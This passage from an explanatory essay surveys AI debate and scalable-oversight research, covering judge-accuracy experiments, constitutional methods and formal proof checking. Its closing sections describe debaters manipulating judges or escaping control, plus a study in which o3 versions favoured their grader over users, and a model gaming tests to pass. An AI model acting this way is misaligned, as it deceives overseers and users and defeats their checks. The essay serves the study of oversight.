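Irving and Leike had different ideas about how people would use such systems. Irving expected that for a while people would mainly ask them questions and could wait a minute for a reply. He did not want the first human-level AI to drive a car, though it might produce data to train a smaller driving system. A user could take a debater's first answer, have it debate itself a thousand times to be surer, or personally judge a few debates to learn the reasons. Leike expected people to build agents that work with a mouse and keyboard. Both uses are now common, but agents that browse the web and write software take long series of actions, and a separate debate about each action would be expensive.

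### Stories that the judge cannot read

Most tests of debate in ordinary language work like the digit game, with a story in place of the image. Only the debaters, not the judge, can read the story. The questions usually come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions that readers can't answer by skimming the long texts they are based on. One debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one.

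The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the text wrote one argument for each answer. Judges who saw the arguments did no better than judges who did not, although short excerpts from the text did help. A second experiment the same year added a round of counterarguments, but accuracy again hardly changed.

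Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters were also people, but they argued at greater length and could show the judge short, verified quotations. For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement called consultancy. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

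Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the judges' errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which a more skillful debater could avoid. Eliminating all of those errors would raise accuracy from 84% to about 91%. In consultancies, 52% of the errors happened because the adviser withheld relevant evidence from the judge, and a more skillful adviser would be better at withholding it. Stronger AI systems should therefore make judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, provided that dishonest debaters don't improve faster than honest ones.

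In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and used both people and weaker language models as judges.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 88% | 60% with no help |
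| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Weaker language models | 76% | 48% with no help |

The gains of 28 percentage points in the last two rows overstate the value of having debaters oppose each other. A judge with no help sees only the question and two possible answers, so guessing would give an accuracy near 50%. Debaters who quote the story supply information as well as arguments, and the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues had shown that excerpts alone help. The ten-point gain in the first row is a fairer measure, because the single adviser could also quote the story.

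Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by having them write several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The judges became more accurate, so persuasive skill helped the honest side more, at least on these questions. This is encouraging because one of the main worries in 2018 was that training AI systems to be convincing would teach them to deceive.

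Training optimizes arguments more strongly than selecting the best of several does. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model on debates against itself, with another language model as the judge. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. The gain is small and comes from the same kind of reading task, but it is direct evidence for the 2018 hope that self-play would favor honesty.

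### When the judge can see everything

Debate is meant for cases where the judge lacks the understanding to follow an argument, such as one about physics. These are harder than cases where the judge only lacks information, such as the text of a story. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano imagined an intelligent person, practiced at judging debates, who knows no calculus and has to decide between two quantum physicists who disagree about the result of an experiment. The judge could not form a reasonable picture of the theory during the debate. Christiano could imagine debate working in this case but called it "an incredibly intimidating prospect." He said experts can often convince someone who knows slightly less than they do, but society has a poor record when the gap in knowledge is large.

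In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of gaps between judge and debaters. Some tasks were reading questions with the text hidden from the judge. Others covered mathematics, programming, logic and interpreting images, and there the judge had the same material as the debaters but was a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters chose which answer the adviser argued for. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the text was hidden, but the results of that comparison on the other tasks were mixed.

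The most important limitation of the evidence for debate is that judges cannot always check what debaters show them. A quotation can settle a question about a story, as a revealed pixel can settle a question about an image, but a line of algebra does not help a judge who cannot tell whether it is correct. Kenton and colleagues used models that had not been specially trained to debate or judge, and training might improve the results.

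"On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs" (2024) also tested debates in which the models chose which answer to defend, as in the original proposal. When the models could choose, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debates than in consultancies, where a single model argues for one answer. Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller than in earlier experiments.

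*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how quickly oversight fails as the overseer's opponent becomes more capable than the overseer. It treated oversight as a game between the two and measured the gap in ability in Elo points, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage scores about 91%. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in the debate game, compared with 10.0% when the overseer had to find a backdoor in code. Debate had the highest success rate of the four games at that gap, but a method that fails about half the time is not enough for a system that people cannot check in any other way.

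Christiano told 80,000 Hours that a judge who is wrong 40% of the time at random would be "totally fine," because such errors average out in training. He was more concerned about questions on which judges are consistently wrong.

Irving and colleagues had wanted to test this kind of bias early. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had language models debate disputed factual claims about COVID-19 in front of human judges who held either mainstream or skeptical views. Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. The gain was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for skeptics, whose prior beliefs more often hindered their judgment. On these questions, both groups were above the threshold that Irving and Askell had proposed. Experts could establish whether each claim was true, so the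 experiment did not test how debate affects judgments on questions of value.

### As capable as unrestricted AI

The 2018 researchers thought their methods had to be competitive as well as safe. Leike and colleagues wanted training to be "economical," meaning that an aligned agent should cost no more and perform no worse than any other. Otherwise developers would have a reason to build unaligned ones. Christiano had the same aim. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, a conversation AI Impacts published in 2019, contrasts it with MIRI's goal of building one narrow aligned AI without destroying the world.

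Christiano used the example of a particle accelerator to explain the consequences of falling short. Suppose an AI system proposes a design for one and gives reasons that nobody can follow. People can either build it and see what happens or refuse. If they always refuse, they give up every design that is better than the ones they understand, and a less careful competitor may build those designs anyway. A debate that let people see why the design was good would remove the dilemma.

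Plain reward modeling has met this standard well. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model learned from people's comparisons to train versions of GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training lowered scores on some standard language tests, but the researchers reduced these losses by mixing in ordinary text prediction. Reward modeling, the first step of the recursive scheme, therefore made a model far more useful for its size, which gave developers a commercial reason to adopt the method.

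No comparable result exists for the parts of the schemes that go beyond human judgment. None of the debate experiments above trained a leading model by debate and compared it with a model trained another way with similar resources. The mixed results of Kenton and colleagues also give developers little reason to add a second debater on tasks where the judge does as well alone.

Developers found another source of reward for many difficult tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason at length from rewards that a program could compute. The program compared the final answer with the known one in mathematics and ran tests in programming. For the first version of the model, the Chinese company DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because large-scale reinforcement learning might exploit them. Leike and colleagues had called the same problem possibly the greatest weakness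 of their approach.

This moved a number of tasks into the column for algorithmic signals in the 2018 table of training signals, but it did little for the last column, which covers tasks beyond human judgment. There is no test for whether a transit system is the best one for a city, as there is for whether a program gives the right output. Models that have learned to reason on checkable problems may also reason better about transit systems, but people still can't judge the results.

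### The shrinking human share

Christiano expected people to do less and less of the work. He told 80,000 Hours that by the end of training a superintelligent system, "the human's role becomes kind of minimal," and several copies of the current AI would oversee its successor. He compared this to 20 people supervising one slightly smarter person. The difference would be tiny because each copy would be only one small training adjustment behind the new system. In the paper, Christiano and colleagues expected that a sophisticated enough model might even take over finding useful subquestions.

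Leike and colleagues compared recursive reward modeling to a company. Each manager judges only the people who report to them, with help from other teams, and the user gives instructions to the chief executive.

The human share of supervision has shrunk, as expected, though partly through a different method. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes one such method. People wrote a short list of principles. A language model criticized its own answers in light of a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the revised answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the researchers used its choices, in place of human judgments about harmful content, to train a reward model. People still judged how helpful the answers were.

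*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method that OpenAI used for its reasoning models. A model first wrote answers with the company's safety rules in its prompt. It then trained on those answers without the rules in its prompt, so that it learned to recall the rules and reason from them. A second model with access to the rules then scored new answers. The first stage resembles one round of amplification and distillation, because it trains a model to do alone what it can do with help. But the help was a set of rules written by people, and nobody repeated the round to reach answers beyond human judgment.

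These methods have a person write rules and a model apply them, whereas the 2018 proposals help people judge results themselves. In recursive reward modeling, for example, a helper gives a person enough information to judge a result. The newer approach needs less human labor, and because people can judge most harmful requests, they can check a sample of the model's verdicts. But for a task beyond human scale, nobody could tell whether the model had applied the rules correctly.

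Leike later put more weight on handing work to AI. He had worked on recursive reward modeling at DeepMind, joined OpenAI in early 2021, and by 2023 was co-leading its new superalignment team (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one within four years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said he thought evaluation was easier than generation in alignment research too, so people could let AI systems do part of the research and check the results. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

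Laboratories report using parts of the 2018 proposals. OpenAI's critic models help people find faults in code, and DeepSeek trained one proof checker with the help of another. None of the published accounts describes training a leading model on the verdicts of debates, on answers that a person put together with help from copies of the model, or on the judgments of people assisted by a chain of helpers. Companies keep much of their training secret, so they may do more than they publish.

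### A proof thousands of pages long

One of the debate paper's examples has become a test of how much people can do without debate. Irving and colleagues imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other, Bob, replies that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6. They continue until they disagree about a single inference simple enough for the judge to check, even if the judge doesn't know what the terms mean.

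Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical, or a person might lose track of a long debate. They considered a judge who can understand only three of a debate's hundred statements at a time. In theory that is enough if each step can be judged on its own, but they suspected that people restricted in this way would make more mistakes.

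A proof checker is an automated judge of this kind. In a language such as Lean, the author writes every step of a proof in a form that a program can verify against fixed rules. Because the program checks every step, it doesn't need to understand the subject or have an opponent point out which steps to examine. The checker also provides the algorithmic training signal that mathematics had seemed to lack for proofs too long for people to read.

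Google DeepMind used that signal to train AlphaProof, described in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean and trained on each one the checker accepted, which made it better at finding the next. This is the loop of AlphaGo Zero and Expert Iteration, with the proof checker in place of the rules of Go. Amplification was designed to keep that loop without an outside objective, but in formal mathematics the proof checker provides one.

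In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 47,000 hours to read it, or more than 20 years of full-time work. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed five days after the first, and would still take more than 200 hours to read at the same speed. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed that version with his own computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof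 of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The checker needed no judge to follow a debate and no debater to find the first mistake, so for this example it is a better solution than the one Irving and colleagues proposed. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but this is a much smaller task than reading the proof, since the statement and its definitions are short. Mathematicians who want to know why the result is true also have to study the argument, because the checker confirms only that it is true.

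In 2019 Irving told the Future of Life Institute that existing theorem provers probably had small bugs, so nobody could rely on them against a superintelligent system. He suggested asking AI systems trained through debate for a perfect theorem prover, and then for a proof that some better alignment method works. AI systems have since found very long proofs without any training in debate. But nobody has stated precisely what it means for an AI system to do what people want, and a checker cannot confirm a proof about alignment without such a statement.

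Like alignment, most tasks beyond human scale can't be fully stated in formal terms. Part of the question of whether a program leaks user data can be, for instance as a requirement that no message ever reaches a certain file, but there is no such formal statement of whether a policy is good for a country. Debate and the other two schemes remain relevant to questions like the latter, while a simpler method is increasingly available for tasks where success is easiest to confirm.

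### Dangers that better judgments leave in place

None of the researchers expected a better training signal to be enough. Irving and colleagues listed problems that debate does not address: an attacker can cause a mistake by slightly altering a model's input, conditions can change after training, and an agent can do harm while it is still learning, so training could be dangerous even if the finished debaters would be honest. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that his scheme dealt only with specifying what people want, and that making a system reliable under unusual conditions and finding out how reliable it is were separate tasks. He wanted the field to pursue many approaches at once.

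A very capable debater might also try to manipulate the judge directly. Irving and colleagues thought it unlikely that one short sentence could talk a person into something dangerous, so they suggested keeping statements short and letting the opponent point out any attempt. This protection fails if the first successful attempt frees the system from human control, because the opponent's reply would come too late.

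Irving considered interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, the most important addition to debate. If Alice and Bob are the two debaters, Bob can always say that Alice is hiding a malicious thought, but the judge can't check this. If Bob could point to the thought, the judge would have evidence. "AI safety via debate" suggested a simple version in which each debater sees the other's internal activity from earlier turns. A debater could then easily discover the other's deliberate lies, but might still find them hard to refute in front of a person.

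Christiano similarly distinguished two jobs for the team of AI copies that oversees a new system in amplification. The team has to judge the system's work well and make sure the system behaves in situations outside its training. One method for the second job is adversarial training, in which the team invents situations where the system might misbehave and makes them look real. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that researchers did not yet understand this second job well. Some critics thought it was impossible. Others thought the whole scheme was unnecessary, because a system only slightly more capable than people might be enough to make the world safer.

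Later work on debate has kept this division. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Irving, 2025) sets out four things a developer would have to show: that the system is good at the debate game, that being good at the game means being honest most of the time, that the system will stay honest in use, and that occasional errors will not be disastrous. The experiments with human and model judges bear mainly on the second claim.

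*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) shows why a good judge may not be enough for the third. The researchers examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

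All three 2018 proposals aim to make the grader reward what people want. To the extent that they succeed, a model that seeks the grader's approval and a model that cares about the user will behave alike in training, so their scores won't distinguish them. They will behave differently when the grader's approval and the user's interests diverge. For example, if the user wants a program that works but an approval-seeking model believes its grader only checks whether tests pass, the model will make the tests pass in any way it can.

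Better grading still helps under this interpretation because it leaves fewer situations in which earning a high grade differs from doing what people intended, and it teaches a reward-seeking model fewer false lessons. But better grading alone cannot make the model care about anything other than the grade. Debate is particularly vulnerable to this problem because it rewards winning. Irving acknowledged in 2019 that a debater might learn a lot about the world and develop goals of its own, since winning "is not exactly aligned."

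The study is limited evidence about these schemes because it covers one run of one model, and the researchers created the conflict by teaching the model beliefs about its grader. Nobody has repeated it with models trained by debate or recursive reward modeling, where the grader would look harder for deception. A useful follow-up would test whether a grader that catches more dishonest answers produces models that are less focused on the grader, or only models that predict it more accurately.
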